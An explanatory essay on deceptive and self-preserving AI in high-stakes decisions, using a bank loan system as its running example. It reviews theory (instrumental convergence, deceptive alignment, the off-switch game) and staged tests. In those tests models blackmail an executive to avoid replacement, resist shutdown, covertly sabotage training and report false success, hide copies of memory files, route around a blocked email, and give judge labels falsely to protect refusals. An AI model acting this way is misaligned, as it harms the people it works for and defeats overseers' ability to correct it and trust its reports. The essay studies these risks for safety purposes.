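# Deceptive or self-preserving AI in consequential decisions: how the risk grows with authority and what oversight it needs

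## What the terms mean and why an AI system might deceive or protect itself

Banks, hospitals, government offices and armed forces are using artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions about credit, treatment, benefits and defence. Some of these systems only advise, while others act and a person learns of it later or not at all. Researchers worry in particular that a system may mislead the people who rely on it or interfere when they try to stop or change it. Either behaviour does little damage in a system without authority, but may do a great deal in one that moves money or orders treatment without supervision.

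Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve small business loans. Because the system already holds the data, the bank also has it write the yearly report on its own performance, which a committee relies on when deciding whether to renew the system. One year, defaults rise. In its report, the system puts the worst loans in a category called "under restructuring", which is excluded from the default rate, and recommends renewal. Each figure is accurate under the definition given beside it, but the committee concludes that the loans are sound and renews the system.

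No one could tell from the report alone how this happened. The system may have misread the restructuring rules. The head of lending may have told it to write the report that way. Or the system may have written it that way because such reports keep it in service. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so each needs a term with a fixed meaning.

### Agents and their authority

An AI agent is an AI system that not only produces text but also takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, moving money or changing records. The loan system is an agent if its approval releases the money. A system's affordances are what it could act on, and its permissions are what its operator has authorised it to do. The two can differ. For example, a system with permission only to read loan files may hold a password that would also let it edit them. Both depend on the deployment context, which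 is where the operator uses the system and for what purpose.

Decision authority is how far a system's output takes effect without a person. It has four levels.

| Level of authority | In the loan case | When a person can catch a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| It advises | The system assesses the applicant; a loan officer forms her own view and decides | While she is still weighing the application |
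| It proposes and a person approves | The system drafts an approval, which takes effect when the officer signs | At the signature |
| It decides and a person reviews afterwards | The system releases the money; the officer checks the file the following week | After the money has gone |
| It decides alone | The system releases the money and nobody looks at single loans | When defaults or complaints mount up |

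The level on paper can overstate the person's role. An officer who signs several hundred drafts a day is likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, so her signature adds little scrutiny. The level can also differ between a system's tasks. The bank's system decides on loans alone but only advises on whether the committee should renew the system. Because the committee has no other source of information, that advice largely determines the decision.

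### Deception, and what resembles it

Deception means causing others to hold false beliefs because this serves the system's task or aim. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes the same approach. It borrows its framework from studies of animal signalling, where a biologist can call a signal deceptive without knowing what the animal has in mind. In its formal definition, a sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, if the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and if the belief differs from the sender's own.

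That last condition does not require the belief to be false. If the loan system estimated losses at 8 per cent and its report led the committee to believe 3 per cent, the report would count as deceptive even if losses came out at 3. The everyday notion of deception and the definition given above both require a false belief. Still, the survey's version makes clear that an investigator has to look for a gap between what the system computed and what it conveyed.

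An error involves no such gap. A system that misreads a date conveys the wrong date because that is the date it computed. Hallucinations are errors in which the system invents facts, such as a court ruling or a credit history that does not exist. Chen and colleagues distinguish hallucination from deception because a system that hallucinates gains nothing from the receiver's response. They add that hallucination reflects a lack of capability, whereas deception often accompanies greater capability. If they are right, a bank can hope that a more capable model will invent fewer facts, but it can't assume the model will also be less deceptive.

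Obedience to a harmful user is a separate case. If the head of lending orders the system to hide the defaults and it complies, the head of lending has deceived the committee. The remedy is to control who may give the system instructions and to keep a record of those instructions. The case is harder when he asks only for a report that will secure renewal and the system comes up with the restructuring category on its own. This is deception as defined here, because the system chose a dishonest way to reach the goal he set.

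The direction of the mistakes helps to tell these apart. Careless errors should sometimes make the system look worse than it is. If all twenty misclassified loans make it look better, that suggests something other than carelessness, but doesn't prove it, since lopsided training data can also produce lopsided errors. A better check is to have the system write the same report for a reader with no say over its renewal. If the restructuring category disappears, its effect on the committee was part of why the system used it.

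Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system running, unmodified or in its role against the wishes of those entitled to change that. Restarting after a power cut does not count, because nobody entitled to object has objected. The system behind the loan report would be protecting its role if it shaped the report to win renewal from a committee that would otherwise have refused. A system can preserve itself openly, for example by disabling a shutdown command and recording in its log that it has done so. It can also deceive for reasons unrelated to self-preservation.

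Both behaviours are usually signs of misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims other than those its developer or operator intends. A system's ability to deceive is different from its propensity to deceive, which is how often it does so when it could. Nearly any system that writes fluent reports can write a misleading one. The outcome people fear most is loss of control, in which they cannot direct, correct or stop a system. Loss of control is active if the system works against them, and passive if they have handed over decisions that they can no longer follow.

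### Why switching a system off defeats almost any goal

The oldest explanation of why an AI system might protect itself assumes no malice and very little about the system's psychology. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that a robot whose only purpose is to play chess will, without special precautions, resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that is off can't play chess, so if its actions are scored by how much chess gets played, letting someone turn it off scores very badly and preventing that scores well. The same argument applies to a system whose only purpose is to approve loans.

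The same reasoning applies to changes to the robot's goal. If a technician reprograms the robot to play draughts, it will play less chess, so resisting the technician also serves its current goal. Self-preservation therefore includes avoiding modification. For software, avoiding modification may matter even more than survival, because stopping one of many copies does little to hinder the goal if the others still pursue it.

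The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would share a few intermediate ones, including self-preservation, because these help with nearly any goal (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions exceptions, which it calls "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

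Other limits on the argument matter more to an operator. It applies only if the goal extends into the future, the system's continued operation makes success more likely, the system can work this out, and it has some means of acting on the result. A system whose only task is to assess one application finishes in seconds, so a shutdown next month would not affect that task. But a shutdown could stop a system from meeting its goal if it has been told to keep the return on a portfolio above 6 per cent for three years. The bank writes both instructions, so it controls part of this incentive.

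### What training can teach by accident

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its aims into it line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its outputs earn higher scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, points out that this procedure acts on the model's objective only indirectly, by selecting for good output, and that several different objectives can produce the same output.

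In one of the paper's examples, developers reward a cleaning robot for clean floors, but it ends up maximising the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. During training, both goals lead to the same behaviour. In use, the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust again after sweeping, and does so to have more dusty floors to sweep.

The gap widens when the score depends on what a human judge sees. If raters reward reports that describe success, a misleading report of success scores as well as an accurate one. Chen and colleagues list this mismatch between the reward and what the developer wanted among the sources of deception. It can lead to deception even if the system has no plan and no idea that a committee might withdraw it. A loan system trained on reports that committees had praised could learn to use the restructuring category simply because it pleased them. Something similar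 may produce resistance to shutdown. Chin reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, that rewarding only the right final answer in mathematics and programming may teach models to work around obstacles, including shutdown commands.

### Behaving well in training and otherwise in use

*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a hypothetical case it calls deceptive alignment. A model has learned an objective different from the one its developers reward. It has also learned what they reward, and that low scores lead to changes in its parameters. It therefore does what they reward as long as it might be changed, and pursues its own objective afterwards. Raters can in principle catch a misleading report during training, but in this case they would have nothing to catch, because the model does what is rewarded.

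In the paper's illustration, a robot moves on a grid of nine squares. Its developers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs. The first two are training, and the developers can modify it only after those runs. If it goes to B during training, they change its objective to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, they leave its objective unchanged, and it reaches B in the remaining three. Waiting until training ends gets the robot to B more often whenever it expects more than one run afterward, and a commercial system may expect millions.

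Hubinger and colleagues name three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the model's objective must extend across changes to its parameters, because a model that aims only at the present run has no reason to sacrifice that run for later gains. Second, the model must represent that training selects it for something and have some idea of what. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end. This expectation can be mistaken, so a model could defect too early and be caught.

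How likely all this is remains disputed, and the paper warns against confusing the possible with the probable. The weakest step in its argument is that a model would acquire an objective spanning many episodes, because it is unclear when training would favour one. The paper considers this most plausible where good performance requires planning from one episode to the next, and long-running agents do work of that kind. It also argues that such an objective could persist once formed. Once a model has strategic reasons to do what developers reward, its output no longer depends on its objective, so training has little to act on and may leave the objective unchanged.

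The bank therefore can't rely on a spotless trial record alone to distinguish an honest system from a deceptively aligned one, because both would produce it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, causes a milder form of the same problem. It may change how the model behaves even if the model has no hidden long-term aim.

### Imitating stories about AI

Language models, the systems behind most current agents, first learn by predicting text that people wrote. That text includes decades of fiction in which computers lie to their crews or resist being shut down. When a model faces a situation that resembles such a story, with an AI, a secret and an impending shutdown, the most likely continuation may be for the AI to lie or resist as it does in the fiction. Chen and colleagues count imitation of training data as the most basic of the incentives they describe.

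Some evidence suggests that such text affects a model's behaviour. Chin reports that blackmail in one staged test fell from 65 to 19 per cent after the AI developer Anthropic trained its model Claude on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The training combined the two, so the drop does not show how much the stories contributed. It also does not show that stories caused the blackmail in the first place.

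### The off-switch game

Because goal-directed systems may have a reason to avoid being stopped, designers would like to give them a reason to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes uncertainty about what a person values as that reason. In its model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. The robot's objective is to maximise value for the person, but it is uncertain about U. Saying that the robot "prefers" an option means only that the option has the higher expected value for the person, given that uncertainty.

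A person who knows what is good for her allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average over all possible values of U with each negative value replaced by zero. If the robot decides without asking, it must make the same choice for every possible value of U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, and it is worth strictly more whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

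For example, the loan system might be considering a large loan that would be worth +10 to the bank if it turned out well and −20 if it did not.

| What the system believes | A flawless person decides | The system acts alone | The person wrongly blocks 5% of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.65 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.9 | 9.7 | about 9.4 |

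In the upper row, acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring removes the losses and keeps the gains, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. This gives the system a strong reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a rule against touching it. In the lower row, the system is nearly sure that acting is good, so deferring gains it only 0.2.

This margin is so small that deferring stops being the better choice if the reviewer wrongly blocks just over 2 per cent of good loans. If she blocks 5 per cent, deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10, or about 9.4, so the system acts alone, which is worth 9.7. With the less certain belief, she would have to block about 86 per cent of good loans before the system bypassed her. With a reviewer who wrongly blocks 5 per cent, the system defers as long as it puts the chance of a good outcome below roughly 97.6 per cent.

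Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about the value U of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The net benefit of deferring to a person is σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C). Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend on the action's real value, but not when the robot is confident and she overrules it more or less at random. The paper's example of the latter is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

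*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake, and a flat 5 per cent error rate does not fit that assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes this restriction and describes the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, so the result in the lower row of the table does not depend on an unusual assumption.

A reviewer who approves everything because of automation bias also removes the system's incentive to consult her, since deferring in the 70 per cent case is then worth 1, the same as acting alone. A designer cannot solve the problem by making the system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions.

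The result also depends on the assumption that the robot aims at the person's good. It fails if the loan system has a different aim, such as approving as many loans as possible. Suppose each approval is worth 5 to the system, whatever happens to the bank. Acting alone yields 5. Waiting yields 5 multiplied by the chance that the reviewer agrees, which is less than 5 unless agreement is certain. The system can learn something about the bank's interests from her refusal, but its aim does not include them. So the game shows how a system with the right aim can have a reason to accept correction, but it offers no protection against one that has learned the wrong aim. The paper also notes that if the system could learn about U from some other source, it might do best to disable the switch, find out, and decide afterwards.

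### The objection that machines have no drive to survive

Many people find this line of thought anthropomorphic. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, argues that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate others. On this view, intelligence and the will to power go together in some social animals because evolution produced both, and engineers can build intelligence without the will to power.

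Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the inventors of the off-switch game, argued in a public exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that a robot can have a reason to protect itself without a built-in survival instinct. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and pressing a button would disable that person. However small the chance of interference, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. The argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and enough foresight to see what would prevent it from achieving that goal.

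LeCun replied that he understood this argument but thought it irrelevant. He said the robot would have no reason to stay on once the coffee arrived. In his view, only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, or leave themselves no way to add new terms later. He compared the worry to fearing cars because someone might build one without brakes. Zador doubted that disabling people would be the best plan, since people retaliate.

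The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, as a little algebra shows. Let q be the chance that someone switches the robot off, v the value of the coffee, and c the penalty to the robot for pressing the button. The robot gains by pressing it when q × v is greater than c. Russell's example sets c at zero, so any positive q is enough. Zador's retaliation and LeCun's safeguard terms would both raise c. With a 1 per cent chance of interference and a coffee worth 10, a penalty of 0.1 removes the incentive. The two sides still disagree about whether designers can attach such a penalty to every way of resisting, including those they have not thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, held that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that commercial pressure will put systems on the market before the list is good enough. Russell pointed to Facebook, which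 by LeCun's own account had maximised clicks and later stopped, as a case of capable people giving a powerful system the wrong objective.

LeCun had brought up Facebook to make the opposite point, as an example of a company changing its objectives once problems surfaced. His argument is stronger for a bank that can rewrite its loan system's instructions in an afternoon than for one whose system has come to resist rewriting, or whose system's misleading reports keep it from noticing that anything needs to change.

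The claim that models have foresight can also be challenged. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a pure language model cannot really plan, because it does not search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. He grants that systems that generate many candidate answers and choose among them perform a kind of search, and agents can be built this way. His objection applies only to the explanations that rely on planning. A model could write the bank a misleading report without foresight, by imitating a story or repeating what raters once rewarded.

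Some people who take the danger seriously think it can be fixed. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who took part in the 2019 exchange and later warned publicly about self-preservation and deception, told Fortune (2026) that his recent research points to a technical solution and has made him considerably more optimistic. TurnTrout's *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argues that both camps missed the real issue of how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for the objectives a system might have, or that training produces such behaviour. Observing AI systems could settle part of that question.

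If Omohundro and Russell are right, AI systems should resist a shutdown that would cut a task short, and the resistance should fade once the task is complete. It should appear in systems from unrelated developers even when nobody has mentioned survival, and become more common as systems plan further ahead. If LeCun is right, resistance should be rare in systems with ordinary safeguards and should result from something a developer or tester introduced. A plain instruction or some further training should then remove it, both in the situation that prompted the fix and in new ones. If the cause is imitation, resistance should rise and fall with how closely the situation resembles fiction, even when the stakes for the task stay the same.

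A robot that stops resisting shutdown once it has delivered the coffee fits both accounts, so its behavior can't show which is right. Tests that explicitly instruct a system to allow shutdown provide better evidence. In the staged tests that Chin surveys, such instructions reduced resistance without ending it in some models, which LeCun would not have predicted. But resistance rates also differed widely between developers' models, which would not be expected if having a goal were enough by itself to cause resistance.

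## What staged tests show and how far to trust them

Researchers test for deception and self-preservation by staging situations in which either would benefit the model. They invent a company, give a model a job in it, let it read fictional emails and use simulated tools, and count how often it misbehaves. A bank choosing a loan system will probably see such results before it has any experience of its own. The results measure the model's tendency to misbehave in the staged situation. Whether they also apply to real loan decisions depends on how the testers built the scenario, what they compared it with and how often they ran it.

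### An email agent that learns it will be replaced

In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind, on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that read all the email of a fictional firm and could send messages without approval. Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a newer system and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, and the testers measured how often they did, using 100 samples for each rate.

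The tests varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the firm's. In the goal conflict, the model was instructed to serve American interests while the firm's leaders were turning towards a global strategy. A separate scenario removed the threat of replacement and gave the model a chance to leak defence blueprints to a company that claimed to share the model's goal.

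| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat alone | Leak, with goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | about 0 | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | about 0 | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 0 | about 0 | 44% |

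Without the threat or the conflict, no model blackmailed Kyle, and the only leak was a single sample from Llama 4 Maverick. This control is more informative than any of the high figures because the models could read the compromising emails in these runs too. Access to the emails therefore cannot explain the blackmail by itself, and something about the threat or the conflict triggered it.

These models are now several generations old, and a buyer can learn little about current ones from their rates. The differences between the columns are still useful evidence about why a system would protect itself. GPT-4.1 behaved much as Omohundro and Russell would expect, because a system that only pursues its goal has no reason to resist a successor that will pursue the same goal. It blackmailed Kyle when its successor would have worked against its goal and almost never when the successor had the same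 goals. Claude Opus 4 fits that account badly. It blackmailed Kyle in 86 per cent of samples even though it had no assigned goal and the emails described the new system as a better performer with identical priorities.

The models' written reasoning gave different explanations for this. Some models doubted the claim about the new system. Others reasoned that they had served the firm well, so removing them must be bad for it, and a few invented a rule that permitted self-preservation. Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a drive to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

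Instructions reduced blackmail and leaks but did not stop them. When the testers told Claude Opus 4 not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. In a version that combined the goal conflict with the threat, a ban on disclosing confidential information cut its leaks from 96 to 75 per cent. LeCun's view implies that a plain instruction should have been enough. He could answer that the testers caused the behaviour by giving the model a primary goal that conflicted with its employer's, but that would not explain the 86 per cent rate when they gave it no such goal.

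How often a model leaked the blueprints also depended heavily on the wording of its goal. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 2 per cent of samples when its goal was to put ethical principles first, and in 84 per cent when its goal was to defend individual autonomy. An operator such as a bank writes the goal for the system it uses, so results from a test with the developer's wording may not hold for that system.

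### Telling a model to stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a Palisade Research test with almost no story. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

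The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the resistance rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the testers added that shutdown took priority over the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

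A team at Google DeepMind then tried explaining the shutdown request instead of strengthening it. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team told them how to shut down, which was by calling up the next problem. It also disappeared when the team told them why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after that explanation. So a good part of what Palisade measured was probably confusion between the instruction to finish the problems and the instruction to stop.

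This kind of confusion can still do damage. A loan system told to clear the week's applications and also to stop at midnight faces the same conflict, and the bank may not notice the ambiguity until the system has worked through the night. The DeepMind result suggests a simple precaution, which is to specify in the instructions how the system should stop and that stopping takes priority over finishing.

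Thorstad considers the evidence too thin to show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Palisade used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and the resistance that survived clear instructions came mostly from one model out of thirteen. That is a fair objection to a claim about AI systems in general. But a bank needs to know about the one system it uses, and if its supplier built that system on the model that resisted most, the good behaviour of the other twelve doesn't reduce the bank's risk.

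*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case but doesn't report how often the behavior occurred. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was in charge of a simulated software account, with instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator did so, the model copied its memory files to a public page. Told to take the copy down, it removed the visible request for help and kept another copy hidden. Because the instruction was explicit, confusion seems a less likely explanation here than in the mathematics test, but nobody can tell from one transcript how often the model would do this.

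### Sabotage, fraud and a coached employee

The main part of that July 2026 study, a follow-up to the blackmail tests, does give rates. Lynch and colleagues had an AI auditor play the people and computer systems in each scenario. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts by outcome.

In the sabotage scenario, twelve models each played the research agent of a fictional team at an AI company. The team planned to train another model, and the agent had objected that the training method would stop that model from withdrawing its consent. The project lead had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authority in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, interfered covertly once. None of the other ten models interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs, although all of them sometimes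 blocked or changed the work openly.

In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini made sure that the training would have no effect, then reported a routine success. It didn't disclose the interference when asked for a general status report. It admitted it only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved material and whether the summary left out any changes.

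This was deception as defined earlier, since the model knew what it had done and conveyed something else. The fraud scenario tests whether a model will obey a harmful user. Its user, Marcus, is a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that his investors don't know about. In one run GPT-5.5 helped him deceive the investors by sending eleven of them a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafting a reply that left out the payment, and deleting the line that recorded it. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

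In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a different run, it helped Marcus at first. It then found stronger evidence, passed facts from his files to the lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues also count the warning as a failure, because the model took an irreversible step on private information and might have been wrong about its user.

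The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each outcome, for eight of the models. The last column comes from a scenario about leaking confidential safety results.

| Model | Interfered covertly | Interfered openly | Tampered with records for Marcus | Leaked confidential results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
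| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Grok 4.3 interfered with the research team's work less than most other models did, but tampered with Marcus's records in nearly every run. A strong tendency to do what the user asks could explain both results. A bank that tested only for sabotage might therefore choose the model most willing to help a dishonest head of lending.

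Twenty runs are too few to rank the models precisely. Eleven covert cases in 20 is 55 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 34 to 74 per cent, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars. They also developed the sabotage scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version that would have led it to sabotage.

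The leak scenario produced the study's most ambiguous case. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant on a fictional Anthropic team, found signs that the company was about to overstate a safety result. It raised the concern internally, and leadership told it to drop the matter. After the result came out and a colleague resigned, the model tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, kept her informed as outsiders began to rely on the result, and helped her word a question she posted in a channel shared with other companies. It also told her repeatedly that she did not have to act.

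Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this coaching because it consists of many steps that look reasonable one by one, and they have no automated judge that reliably recognises the pattern. They could count only the runs in which a model itself sent confidential material out of the company. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the troubling transcript, did that in none of its 20 runs, so a table of these rates would have missed its coaching.

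### When the judge has a stake in the verdict

Testers who collect hundreds of transcripts usually have another model classify them, and a Claude model did most of this work for the June 2025 study. Lynch and colleagues examined whether such judges label transcripts accurately when their verdict has consequences. They showed each judge transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's order to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to maintain a political surveillance system. The judge had to label the model as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

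The prompt added that developers would use the non-compliant transcripts to train such behaviour out of future models. With this prompt, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls, and four other Claude models did so in 62 to 83 per cent. The testers then reversed the consequence, so that developers would train against whatever the judge labelled compliant. Errors fell to 16.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The transcripts and the correct answer were unchanged, so the stated use of the label must have caused most of the errors.

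In some of the models' written reasoning, the judge acknowledges the refusal and then picks the other label to protect it. Judges from other developers were wrong in only 1 to 14 per cent of calls. But Lynch and colleagues chose the kind of refusals that Claude models often treat as morally important, and did not search for topics that might sway other developers' models.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 7 and 23 per cent, but several judges then declined to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Mythos Preview still gave wrong labels in 4 per cent of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27 per cent. Without the sentence about training, Mythos Preview still erred in 28 per cent of calls.

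If a supplier's report relies on an AI judge, the bank needs to know what the judge was told about how its verdicts would be used, and whether people read a sample of the transcripts to check those verdicts. The judge's settings also affect the results. The measured error rate of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 50 to 74 per cent when the testers allowed it longer answers, because the old limit had cut off some calls before the model reached its wrong label.

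### Lessons from the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers reported astonishing feats, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, after which funding for the field collapsed.

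Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, and they do not dismiss the danger. They criticize researchers in the field for relying on anecdotes, often leaving out control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in loaded words. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claims to him that it is blind. Most retellings omit that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model.

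On shutdown tests, they argue that a model given two contradictory orders will waver between them whatever the orders are about. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. The DeepMind result supports their argument, since clearer instructions removed the resistance.

The blackmail study had a control condition that gave a clear result, so the complaint about missing controls does not apply to it. However, the testers had closed off every other way for Alex to protect its goal. Employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such a scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail but reveals little about how often it would do so in ordinary work.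 They compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but obeys the law in his own life.

Comparing the model to an actor is only partly useful to an operator. An agent with a working email account sends real messages whatever role it is playing, and the role doesn't reduce the harm to the person who receives them. But the model's behaviour does depend on the scenario, as an actor's depends on the script. A model that blackmails when a story all but calls for it may process ten thousand loan files without incident, and a test that contains only the story cannot predict whether it will.

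Anthropic had already conceded much of this. Its study says the scenarios forced models to choose between failure and harm, and admits that placing the affair right next to the shutdown may have invited the models to use it. At the time, the company knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common. It defended the method as a way for developers to find failures before their customers do. Lynch and colleagues make the same case for the 2026 scenarios, warn against reading their rates as a ranking, and call for fixed, shared versions of the tests that favour no developer.

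Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal a possible worst case, but want to know whether it repeats. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern of such calls can show which. The label experiment is the best answer to this concern so far. It tests a stated hypothesis by changing only one sentence and repeating the measurement 90 times.

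A reported deception rate depends on how the study defines deception. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models write bids for fictional contracts, with winning the contract as their sole goal. The models were given no permission to deceive, yet 84 to 94 per cent of individual bids counted as deceptive. A bid counted if GPT-4o judged that it contained at least one falsehood. The bids contained three or more on average, so these were not just isolated slips, but the rate would have been the same if each deceptive bid had only rounded up the bidder's experience once. A bank needs to know how serious the lies were before it can interpret a figure like "90 per cent deceptive".

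In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies from this literature more systematically. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all aspects of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating for self-preservation rests on only two studies, one of them Anthropic's blackmail study, and would drop to "speculative" under stricter scoring. None of the 19 studies earned a top mark for holding outside the laboratory.

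Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence. They attach no probability to it, so it does not mean "unlikely". The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it includes neither the 2026 sabotage runs nor any model that a bank would buy today. Uuk and colleagues also doubt that the evidence on the most dangerous behaviours can ever become strong, because a fully realistic test of those behaviours would be dangerous.

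Restricting a system therefore requires less proof than claiming it is safe. A repeatable failure in a believable setting is reason enough to keep a system from acting unsupervised in that setting, even if nobody knows how often the setting occurs. A claim that the system is safe requires a failure rate measured in conditions like those in which it will work.

### What a clean record proves

Newer models do much better on the original blackmail test. Lynch and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in that scenario as 0 per cent. They credit Anthropic with substantial progress, reported in documents accompanying its later models and in a post called *Teaching Claude why*. Training can evidently change this behaviour, as LeCun would have predicted.

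It is less clear how far the change extends. Anthropic published the test's code in 2025, so every developer knows the scenario and can train against it, or unintentionally train on text that discusses it. A pass shows only that a model no longer fails in that scenario. New scenarios are needed to show that it has learned something more general, and the evidence from them is mixed. Six later Claude models went through the sabotage and fraud scenarios or the label experiment. None of those in the sabotage scenario hid any interference, but most of those that served as judges gave false labels to protect a refusal they approved of.

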